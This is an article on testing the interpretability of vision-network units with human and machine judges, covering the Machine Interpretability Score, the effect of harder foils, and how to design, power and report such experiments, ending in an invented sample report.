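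Machine judges are far cheaper than human ones. EleutherAI put the cost of automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a machine's answers are useful here only if they match people's, and researchers have mostly checked for that match with easy foils.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents the best-tested machine judge for images. The judge answers the standard two-query trial using DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar two images look to people. DreamSim converts each image into a list of numbers using several vision networks, which its developers fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

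Call the target t, the foil f, the nine activating references A and the contrast panel C. The judge compares each query with all eighteen references and averages the similarities within each set. Let s(t, A) be the target's average similarity to the activating references, and so on. The judge then calculates how much better the target fits A than C, and subtracts the same quantity for the foil:

D = [s(t, A) − s(t, C)] − [s(f, A) − s(f, C)]

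A logistic function turns this margin into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αD))

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises with the margin. The researchers fitted only this parameter, using 5% of the units with human scores, so that the machine's scores would cover about the same range as people's.

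The published value, α = 0.16, can't be right if the formula is used as printed. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so D is at most 4 and p is at most 0.65, yet some units score 0.99. The researchers may have divided D by 0.16 instead of multiplying, which would allow such scores.

Rearranging the margin shows where the foil enters:

D = [s(t, A) − s(f, A)] + [s(f, C) − s(t, C)]

The first bracket measures how much more the target resembles the activating references than the foil does. The second captures the elimination shortcut by measuring how much more the foil resembles the contrast panel than the target does. This judge always uses elimination and gives it the same weight as similarity to the activating references, whereas a person might not use it.

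The headline scores are all based on minimally activating foils, because the researchers drew each trial's images as in the 2023 study. The foil therefore tends to resemble the contrast panel, which makes the second bracket large.

### Agreement with people on easy foils

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the crowd workers' scores from 2023 and found a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. They estimated that noise in the human scores, which rest on about 30 answers each, would limit any judge's correlation with them to about 0.82.

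They also tested whether MIS could predict human scores on new units. Among the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, they chose the 42 with the highest MIS in each network (averaging 0.99 in both) and the 42 with the lowest (averaging 0.63 and 0.59). The 236 new participants scored highest on the units predicted to be easy and lowest on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between human and machine scores was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get.

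This is strong evidence that the MIS can replace people on the standard test, but weaker evidence that it identifies units people understand. Elimination raises both scores, so some of the 42 "easiest" units may have ranked as easy partly because of their foils.

The correlation across whole networks was even higher, at 0.98, but that is a less demanding check. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, an older similarity measure, the correlation across networks was again 0.98, but the correlation across units fell to about 0.5. So a judge can rank networks well and still be poor at identifying which units people understand.

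The 0.98 may also depend on differences in difficulty between the tests. It covers 14 conditions because the 2023 study tested two of its nine networks in several settings. The additional settings were probably the versions with less extreme queries. An earlier draft, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, plots human scores for these conditions on an axis from 0.60 to 0.90, whereas every network scored about 80% on the easy version with photographs.

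If so, the MIS tends to fall when human scores fall, which is encouraging. But a correlation that pools easy and hard conditions is weak evidence of agreement within either group. Suppose nine conditions average 80% and five average 60%, for both people and the machine, with a standard deviation of two points within each group. The pooled correlation would be about 0.96 even if human and machine scores were unrelated within each group.

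### Scores for 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the MIS to more than 70 million units in 835 vision networks. They estimate that using human judges would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5), whereas the 2023 study had found no such relationship when the references were photographs. Deeper layers generally scored higher than earlier ones, except near the two ends of the network.

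They also tracked the average score of a ResNet-50 during training. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that networks first learn simple features such as colours and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognize.

The network scored above chance even before training, when the images that activated its units most differed strongly in colour from those that activated them least. Colour is enough to tell these two sets apart, but it wouldn't help if the foil had the same colours as the target. A network full of colour detectors might therefore lose much of its advantage with harder foils.

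The easy foils also make it hard to compare sparse autoencoders with single units, because single units already score high. On one GoogLeNet layer, where single units averaged 0.91, autoencoders showed no strong benefit. On a ResNet-50 layer that started at 0.85, autoencoders scored up to 0.92.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison of networks with harder queries, taken from the 98th and 2nd percentiles of each unit's activations. GoogLeNet appears to stay ahead of the other networks from the 2023 study, though a few of those seem to change places. No people judged these trials. The workers in 2023 judged queries from other percentiles, so the two sets of trials also differ in difficulty.

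The researchers warn that developers might optimize networks for the MIS and end up with high scores but units that are hard to understand. Under the formula, this could happen if training raised the second bracket by making each unit's least activating images more alike, which would not help people understand what activates the unit.

### Judges that use no contrast panel

The judge that Klindt and colleagues built in 2023 compares the queries only with the activating references, and it counts right and wrong choices instead of averaging probabilities.

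To check the machine judge against people, they gave it the queries that crowd workers had seen and measured how well it predicted the workers' choices. With LPIPS as the similarity measure, the AUC was at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, and the match was good only in the earlier layers of ResNet-50. They therefore limited their later analysis of ResNet-50 to an early layer of a version trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories.

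Their harder trials used this second network, with no human answers for comparison. The easiest trials drew on the whole activation range, and the hardest only on a narrow band around the middle, such as the 45th to 55th percentile. According to the description of the plot, the references came from the narrower band too. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from less informative references rather than more similar queries.

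The judge often scored near 100% on ordinary trials, so Klindt and colleagues preferred the interpretability index, which is the average similarity among a feature's five most activating images. The index uses no foils, so it avoids this ceiling but cannot distinguish a "dog" feature from a "wet nose" feature if all five images show dogs.

*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026), a conference poster, uses similarity models such as DreamSim and LPIPS for two odd-one-out tasks. One measures how consistent a feature's most activating inputs look. The other, cross-odd-one-out, measures how many distinct concepts a set of features covers. The abstract does not give the source of the odd item or any comparison with people on these tasks. The method relies on the similarity models having been trained to mimic human judgements.

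The source of the odd item matters as much here as in any intruder task. If the item comes from an unrelated feature, a bird detector and a feather detector could both get perfect scores.

A common way to automate the choice of the odd one out also fails badly with edited images. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) describes a method that computes the similarity of each pair among three images and picks the image outside the most similar pair. Suppose we are testing a feather unit with a bird, a copy of that image with the plumage covered, and a different bird. The two copies will almost certainly be the most similar pair, so the rule will pick the different bird, which does activate the unit, instead of the covered copy. The rule could be wrong on every trial of this kind, though it would work well if the intruder were a lorry.

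### When the decisive part is small

The MIS has a related problem with near-miss foils. Suppose a unit responds to feathers, its activating references show birds, and its contrast panel shows lorries. The target is a bird with an average similarity of 0.60 to the bird references and 0.25 to the lorries. The similarities in the table are invented, and the probabilities assume that the judge divides the margin by 0.16.

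| Foil | Similarity to birds | Similarity to lorries | Margin D | Probability of a right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 98% |
| A bat against the same sky | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 69% |
| The same bird, plumage covered | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 53% |

For the lorry, the margin is (0.60 − 0.25) − (0.25 − 0.55) = 0.65. Nearly half of it (0.30) comes from the lorry's resemblance to the contrast panel. Without the panel, the probability would be 90%.

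Covering the plumage might remove most of the unit's activation, but it leaves the bird's outline, beak, legs and background in place. The similarities therefore barely change, and the machine's probability is 53%, close to chance. A person's answer would depend on whether the references had made the feathers obvious, but we can't tell from the machine's probability whether they did.

DreamSim may be accurate in rating the two copies as very similar overall, since people would say the same. But a person can ignore that resemblance and look only at the part that seems to matter.

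The MIS can do this only to a limited extent. It averages cosine similarities, so D depends only on how the two queries differ along the direction from the average contrast image to the average activating reference. When the references show birds and the contrast images show lorries, that direction mostly separates birds from vehicles. If the contrast images showed bats and plucked chickens instead, feathers would count for more, so a closely matched panel might help the machine as well as the person.

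The way the judge reports its choice also matters more when the foils are near-misses. If the margin were 0.02 on every trial, the MIS would be 0.53, but a judge that picked the query with the larger value, as Klindt and colleagues' judge does, would score 100%. Neither score would measure how often a person notices the difference.

Such a small margin can also easily change sign. In a test with two patched copies, the patch might cover the sky in the target and the plumage in the foil. If hiding the sky lowers the target's similarity to the birds to 0.56 while the foil's stays at 0.58, the margin becomes −0.02 and the machine favours the wrong copy.

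Zimmermann and colleagues suggest trying vision-language models, which can also describe what the references share. Such a judge could in principle name the feathers and then look for them. Researchers would still need to test it with hard foils, since a capable model can rely on a crude cue, as Claude did with amino acids in the protein intruder test.

### What a check across difficulties would need

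People and the machine should judge the same features, in the same trials, with several kinds of foil. A study could start with minimal foils, then use less extreme ones, look-alikes and near-misses, keeping the references and targets fixed where the design allows. It should report the correlation between human and machine scores across features separately for each kind of foil, because pooling the kinds can produce a correlation that is absent within each one.

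Researchers should also compare the average scores of human and machine judges, because a machine could rank features as people do and still score 20 points lower on near-misses. That gap wouldn't matter for choosing the clearest features, but it would mislead anyone who used the machine's score to predict human accuracy.

Comparing the two judges' answers trial by trial would show whether they find the same trials hard. The comparison has to account for chance agreement, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree. If a person is right on 80% of trials and a machine on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 74%. On harder trials, where both are right 67% of the time, they will agree on 56%. Only agreement above these levels suggests that they find the same trials hard.

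A machine judge also needs a control that removes the correct explanation. Chen ran one for text features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. On ordinary stretches of text, the correlation between Jev's predicted activations and the real ones averaged 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so Jev was using the descriptions. In another of Chen's tests, on Neuronpedia's stored snippets, a small model trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. The shuffling control could also be applied to an image judge by giving it another unit's references.

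Harder foils require more human answers per feature because scores bunch together near chance. Suppose features' true scores average 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 30 answers per feature, the standard error is about 9 points, and even a perfect machine judge's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.67 with the human scores. With 120 answers, that limit rises to about 0.87. At the 2023 rate of pay, collecting 120 answers on each of 60 features with four kinds of foil would cost at least $2,000.

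No published study appears to have made this comparison. The 2024 paper comes closest, if its 14 conditions include the harder queries, but it doesn't report how often machine and human judges agree at each level of difficulty. For text, Paulo and Belrose compared machines with people only on the easier version of their intruder test.

Part of the work needs no new participants. The dataset from the 2023 study includes the query images and individual answers, so anyone with the harder trials for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 could compute the MIS on them and compare it with the human scores at each level. There is less human data on near-misses. Crowd workers have judged nine channels of Inception V1 with both minimal foils and patched photographs, enough for a pilot but too few to estimate a correlation well.

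## Designing and reporting a test

Changing the foils can raise or lower a score, so the experimenter should settle the main choices before anyone answers a trial. Designing and reporting a test takes five steps. The running example is an invented channel, number 212 in an image network. Nearly all the photographs that activate it most show wire mesh, such as fences, sieves and loudspeaker covers.

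### Step 1: Write down the claim

A testable claim about interpretability specifies the judges, the explanation they receive and the inputs they have to tell apart. "Channel 212 is interpretable" specifies none of these. A testable version is "People who have studied nine of the photographs that activate channel 212 most strongly can tell photographs that activate it from other photographs of grids." The foils for this claim should be photographs of grids that do not activate the channel.

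| Claim about channel 212 | Foils it implies |
|---|---|
| People can tell its two extremes apart | Minimally activating photographs |
| People can predict when it is active in a given setting | Random inactive photographs from that setting |
| People can tell what activates it from other grids | Look-alikes, such as tennis nets, tiled walls and window panes |
| People know that the mesh itself drives the activation | Near-misses, such as the same photograph with the mesh removed |

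In the second row, the setting matters as much as the sampling rule. Someone using the channel to find fences in street-camera pictures should draw the foils from street cameras, not from ImageNet. The targets should also match the intended use. To support a claim about everyday use, they should come from the whole range over which the channel is active, because the top 200 photographs are too clear to represent that range.

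### Step 2: Use several foil levels on the same features

Testing with foils of only one difficulty can't show whether a score would hold up with harder ones. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has a similar problem, and its classic solution is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter chooses a set of stimulus levels in advance, ideally ranging from one that nobody can detect to one that everybody can, and presents them in random order. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023), in *Psychophysics*, describe the method as reliable but slow. A suitable range is hard to guess beforehand, so a small pilot is useful.

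A staircase is faster because it sets each trial's difficulty based on the previous answers. In the simplest version, the next trial gets harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. This settles at 50% correct, which is useless with two options because 50% is chance. If the trials get harder only after two right answers in a row, the staircase settles where the probability of two right answers in a row is 50%, or at about 71% correct on each trial.

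A staircase collects most of its answers around one level, so the resulting curve may be accurate near that level and poor far from it (Leek, Hanna and Marshall, 1992, *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*). It also needs many trials in sequence from one judge, who in an interpretability test would learn more about the feature with every trial. A staircase suits a pilot, for instance to find a patch size that gives middling scores across many features, but the main test should use constant levels.

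#### The psychometric function

The curve that relates performance to the level of the stimulus is the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the level, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the task gets easier. The guess rate γ is the score when there is nothing to perceive, which is 0.5 with two options. The lapse rate λ is the share of answers that are still wrong however easy the task becomes, because people blink or press the wrong key.

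Ignoring lapses can badly distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill give an example with 50 trials at each of six levels, where the observer's only mistake at the easiest level comes on the last trial. With the lapse rate λ fixed at zero, that mistake cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve that approaches 100% makes an error there almost impossible. When they let λ vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope stays at about 1.06.

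Letting the lapse rate, λ, vary in the fit does not remove all bias. Prins repeated their simulations in 2012 and still found systematic biases in both threshold and slope, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the levels. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting such curves, these biases arise when few or no trials are easy enough for performance to have levelled off. The data then contain almost no information about λ.

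In an interpretability test, the lapse rate should come from trials that require no understanding of the feature, such as those in which one query is a copy of a reference image. A judge who answers wrongly even when the foil is minimally activating may have been distracted, or may not have understood the references. Similarly, the definition of a lapse in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* excludes errors on the easiest stimuli that come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli.

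#### Two axes instead of one

The larger obstacle is that foils don't vary along a single scale x. They differ from the target both in how strongly they activate the feature and in how they look. If the target is a fence, for example, a tennis net can activate channel 212 as little as a lake does, even though the net looks far more like a fence.

| | Foil looks unlike the target | Foil looks like the target |
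|---|---|---|
| Large activation gap | A lake that leaves the channel inactive | A tennis net that leaves the channel inactive |
| Small activation gap | A street scene with a little mesh in the distance | The same fence, half hidden by a hedge |

Minimal, random, look-alike and near-miss foils differ on both axes at once, so a smooth curve through their four scores would have no clear meaning. An experimenter can fit a psychometric function along one axis, for instance by varying the activation gap while holding resemblance roughly constant. Separating the two effects requires all four cells of the table. For such cases, Hexley and colleagues describe maximum likelihood conjoint measurement, which estimates how two physical properties combine in one judgement. Their example is translucency, which depends on how a material scatters light and how much it absorbs.

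The usual formula also can't produce a score below γ. With γ = 0.5, it treats a score of 35% as bad luck, never as a wrong idea that judges share. A better choice is

p = λ + (1 − 2λ) Φ(η)

where Φ is the standard normal curve and η measures how well the judges separate targets from foils. A negative η gives a score below 50%.

Experimenters can therefore still use constant levels, forced choice and lapse rates, as long as they measure and report both the activation gap and the similarity for every level. They can express the activation gap as a percentage of the difference in average activation between targets and minimal foils. Any fixed image-comparison program can measure similarity, unless it also serves as the machine judge.

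#### Keeping everything else the same

All levels should use the same features, references and targets, so that only the foil changes. This is easy to get wrong, as Zimmermann and colleagues found when some units in their harder trials differed between levels.

No judge should see the same target twice, so different judges have to see a feature at different levels. With four levels and 40 trials per judge, each person can judge 40 features once each, ten at each level. The next group of judges sees the same features with the levels rotated, so differences between people largely cancel when we compare levels. Feedback should stop after the practice trials, or judges can learn tricks such as spotting traces of image editing.

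### Step 3: Add controls

In psychophysics, a catch trial often means a trial with no stimulus, which shows how often subjects respond anyway. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* reports an experiment in which animals licked when they detected direct stimulation of their neurons, and its curve fits use the response rate on trials without stimulation as the guess rate. Crowdsourced studies use the same term for a trial with an obvious answer, which exposes careless workers.

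Trials with no explanation, like trials with no stimulus in psychophysics, test whether the guess rate γ is 0.5. This rate can differ between foil levels, so every level needs its own no-explanation trials.

**No references.** Judges see only the two queries, which may give clues to the answer by themselves.

In their elimination control, Colin and colleagues made the references uninformative by replacing the strongest photographs with mid-ranked ones. When the reference is a written description, the equivalent control uses a description of another feature.

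A **simple-rule judge** is a short program that does not use the references and picks the query with more edges, the more colourful query, or the one whose patch hides less of the main object. These rules cost almost nothing to run, so they should be tried before the experimenter pays human judges. A rule that reaches 70% accuracy, as one did on patched photographs, is a reason to make new foils.

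The experimenter runs the network on the final image files, after all resizing, compression and editing, and confirms that each foil's activation of the feature is at or below a limit chosen in advance. For a latent, the limit can be zero. For a channel that takes negative values, it might be the median activation. The experimenter should replace any foils that exceed the limit and report how many there were.

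It also helps to include a feature with a known trigger, such as a colour detector. If judges fail on that feature too, the trials are at fault.

### Step 4: Fix exclusions and sample size in advance

#### Exclusions

Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. They then discarded a worker's answers if the worker

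- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions,
- missed more than one of five catch trials,
- took less than 135 or more than 2,500 seconds overall, or
- chose the query in the same position on more than 90% of trials.

These rules and a limit on attempts at the practice trials removed 43% of the answers. About a fifth of the removed answers were removed only because the worker had already taken part. The wording of each rule matters when the rules remove this many answers, but the paper gives the practice limit as two attempts in the main text and three in the appendix. Publishing the rules in a dated document before data collection would prevent such ambiguity.

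Catch trials are a weak filter by themselves. If participants must answer at least four of five two-option catch trials correctly, 19% of those who guess every time will pass. Colin and colleagues required correct answers on all four of their catch trials. With two options per trial, only 6% of guessers would pass under that rule, but 8% of attentive people who slip on an average of one trial in 50 would fail, compared with 0.4% under the four-out-of-five rule. Combining a lenient catch rule with limits on time and repeated responses is therefore better than using a single strict rule.

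Rules for excluding participants should not depend on their test scores, because such rules will remove people who consistently followed a wrong idea of the feature. Experimenters also need rules for excluding features, because if they drop every feature for which no look-alike turns up, the remaining ones are no longer a random sample of the network's features.

#### How many answers per feature

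If the answers are independent, a score p from n answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% from 30 answers, the standard error is 7.3 points and the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. With 30 answers each, two features' scores have to differ by about 20 points before the difference is convincing. Detecting a difference between a feature at 80% and one at 70%, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes roughly 290 answers on each.

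Thirty answers are too few to rank individual features, but Zimmermann and colleagues chose that number to compare networks. In their pilot study, the first authors and other lab members judged units of GoogLeNet and of a ResNet-50 hardened against misleading images. The two networks differed by 10 points on average, which the researchers considered the smallest difference relevant in practice. The standard deviation among units within a network was 15 points.

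They then calculated that they needed 86 units per network to detect such a difference with 95% probability, using a rank-based test at a significance level of 0.01, which left room for up to five tests. To keep the standard deviation of each unit's score to at most 10 points, they needed 30 answers per unit. At 40 trials per person, 86 units would have required 64.5 people, so they settled on 84 units and 63 people.

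The number of units needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a five-point difference would take about 340 units per network.

#### More features or more answers

For a fixed number of answers, the network's average score is more precise when the answers cover more features. Suppose the features' true scores have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 13 points. With 2,400 answers, the standard error of the network's average is 1.6 points if they cover 80 features and 1.1 points if they cover 240.

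In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues resampled answers about 80 neurons of DINOv2. The average varied by 2.9 points with 10 neurons, 1.4 with 30 and 0.6 with 60. When they kept all 80 neurons but used a single image and three answers for each, it varied by 2.8 points.

The 0.6 understates the sampling error because it measures the distance from the average of the same 80 neurons, and any 60 of them make up three-quarters of that average. The figures for 10 and 30 neurons imply a standard deviation of about 10 points between neurons, so the average of a new sample of 60 from the whole network would have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

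#### What four levels cost

The table applies the 2023 rates to 84 features at four foil levels. The controls use ten answers per feature at each level, because they only need to estimate an average baseline. Cutting a control from 30 answers per feature to ten raises the standard error of that average only from about 1.7 to 2.2 points.

| Condition | Answers per feature | Total answers | People | Pay |
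|---|---|---|---|---|
| With references | 4 × 30 | 10,080 | 252 | $703 |
| No references | 4 × 10 | 3,360 | 84 | $234 |
| Uninformative references | 4 × 10 | 3,360 | 84 | $234 |
| All | 200 | 16,800 | 420 | $1,172 |

Fees and payments to rejected workers make the real cost higher. Including these, Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000 for 76,000 usable answers, or 16 cents each. At that rate, this design would cost about $2,700 per network, plus the cost of making and inspecting the near-misses.

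Using the same features at every level makes the drop in scores between levels more precise to measure. If a feature's scores at two levels have a true correlation of 0.5, the drop has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 points if each level used different features. To test whether a harder foil lowers one network's scores more than another's, we have to compare two such drops. The difference between them has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the study would reliably detect only differences of seven points or more.

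### Step 5: Fit the model and report every level

#### Why the answers are not independent

Thirty answers about a unit are not 30 separate pieces of evidence. Zimmermann and colleagues collected three answers to each set of images, so each unit's score rests on ten sets. If one set has a confusing target, all three people may miss it. With m answers per set and a correlation of r between answers to the same set, n answers are worth only

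n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. If r is 0.3, the 30 answers are worth about 19, and the standard error at 80% rises from 7.3 to 9.2 points.

Some features are clearer than others, so answers about the same feature also resemble one another. If we treated a network's 2,520 answers as independent, the standard error of its average would be 0.8 points, half the 1.6 points implied by the variation between its 84 units.

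Psychologists face this problem when they test the same observer repeatedly. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary regression gives invalid standard errors for repeated responses, because it treats errors within a person like errors between people. In one of the paper's datasets, nine people each completed 560 trials comparing the speeds of moving surfaces by touch. An interpretability study instead has hundreds of judges who each see a feature once, so most of the clustering is by feature and image set. A model that allows only for differences between judges would miss this clustering.

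#### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model gives each source of variation its own term:

η = level + feature + (feature × level) + image set + judge

The first term is a fixed effect, with one value for each kind of foil. The others are random effects, each modeled as a normal distribution around zero with a width estimated from the data. The formula in step 2 converts η into the probability of a right answer, with λ taken from the catch trials. Those trials should include the ones from excluded workers, counted separately, because a lapse rate based only on people who passed the catch rule will be too low.

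The feature × level term matters most for the choice of foils. If its distribution is narrow, a harder foil lowers η by about the same amount for every feature, and the ranking hardly changes. If it is wide, the ranking depends on the foil, and one overall score per feature would be misleading. Comparing raw rankings can't replace estimating this term, because noise alone will reorder features that have 30 answers each.

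The model also pulls extreme scores towards the average. Suppose a feature scores 95% from 30 answers in a network whose features average 80%. If true scores typically differ from that average by 13 points, and the standard error of this feature's score is about 7 points, the best estimate of its true score is roughly 91%. This adjustment matters when selecting the "most interpretable" features, because some of the top scores in a noisy list are high partly by chance.

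Mezzetti and colleagues also describe a simpler two-stage method, which first estimates each person's results and then analyses those estimates. Here, that means calculating one score per feature and level, then treating the features as the data. This gives a sound interval for a network's average, but it can't separate the effects of image sets from those of judges.

The report should give the score at every level next to its measured baseline, along with the raw answers. Readers can then choose how to correct for the baseline.

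### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judges beat chance without references | The queries give the answer away, for example through traces of editing | Run simple rules on the queries and make new foils |
| Judges beat chance with uninformative references but not without any | They match the foil to the contrast panel | Remove the panel, or take it from a different source than the foil |
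| All features score near the ceiling | The foils are too easy | Add look-alikes or near-misses |
| All features score near chance, even one with a known trigger | The activation gap is too small, or some foils activate the feature | Repeat the activation check and widen the gap |
| One feature scores reliably below chance | Judges share a wrong idea, or the code has swapped target and foil | Check the code, then ask judges what they looked for |
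| Rankings change with the foil | Judges understand some features only roughly, or the scores are noisy | Check the width of the feature × level term |
| Judges miss minimal foils but no catch trials | The feature or its references are unclear | Do not count these errors as lapses |
| Near-misses score higher than look-alikes | The queries share their noise, or the edit is visible | Compare the two baselines |
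| A few image sets cause most of the errors | Odd targets or failed edits | Inspect those sets, and report the score with and without them |
| Scores rise during the session | Feedback has taught judges a trick | Stop the feedback and compare early with late trials |

### A sample report

All the details and numbers in this example are invented.

The claim is that people who have studied nine photographs that strongly activate channel 212 can tell other photographs that activate it from photographs of similar grids. The look-alike level tests this claim, and the other three levels show how far it extends.

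The study tested 40 randomly chosen channels, each with 40 image sets. Reference images came from ranks 1 to 360 of 1.28 million photographs, and targets came from ranks 361 to 400. The trials had no contrast panel. Each judge saw every channel once, with ten at each foil level, and received feedback only during practice.

Of the 1,250 people recruited as judges, 170 were excluded for failing checks published before the study began. Among the rest, 480 saw the references, 480 saw none, and 120 saw references from the middle of the ranking. Before the exclusions, judges missed 2% of catch trials.

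**Foil checks.** The researchers checked the foils for channel 212 on the final image files and replaced five of the 160 because they activated the channel above its median. Two people inspected every edit. In the near-miss trials, the editor also altered the target, replacing an object of similar size elsewhere in the photograph.

**Results for channel 212.** Each score and each baseline is calculated from 120 answers, three for each image set. The activation gap is given as a percentage of the gap for minimal foils, and similarity ranges from 0 to 1.

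| Foil source | Activation gap | Similarity to target | Baseline, no references | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal: the 40 lowest-ranked photographs | 100% | 0.22 | 50% | 95% | 88–98% |
| Random: any photograph below the median | 71% | 0.25 | 51% | 90% | 82–95% |
| Look-alike: the photograph most similar to the target among those below the median | 66% | 0.58 | 52% | 70% | 60–79% |
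| Near-miss: the target photograph with the mesh replaced by a plain surface | 48% | 0.86 | 61% | 65% | 54–74% |

The intervals allow for a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same image set, so 120 answers give about as much information as 86 independent ones. With mid-ranked references, judges scored 50%, 53%, 50% and 60% at the four levels, with 30 answers at each level.

**Interpretation.** Against look-alikes, the references raised the score by 18 points (95% interval 4 to 33), which supports the claim. People can often distinguish what activates channel 212 from other grids, though they are still wrong on three trials in ten. Against near-misses, the gain was 4 points (−10 to 19), so the study gives no good evidence that people know the mesh itself drives the activation. The 61% baseline suggests that judges could sometimes see which photograph had lost its main object. Confirming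 a 4-point gain would take about 3,000 answers in each condition, so for the next study, improving the edits should come before recruiting more judges.
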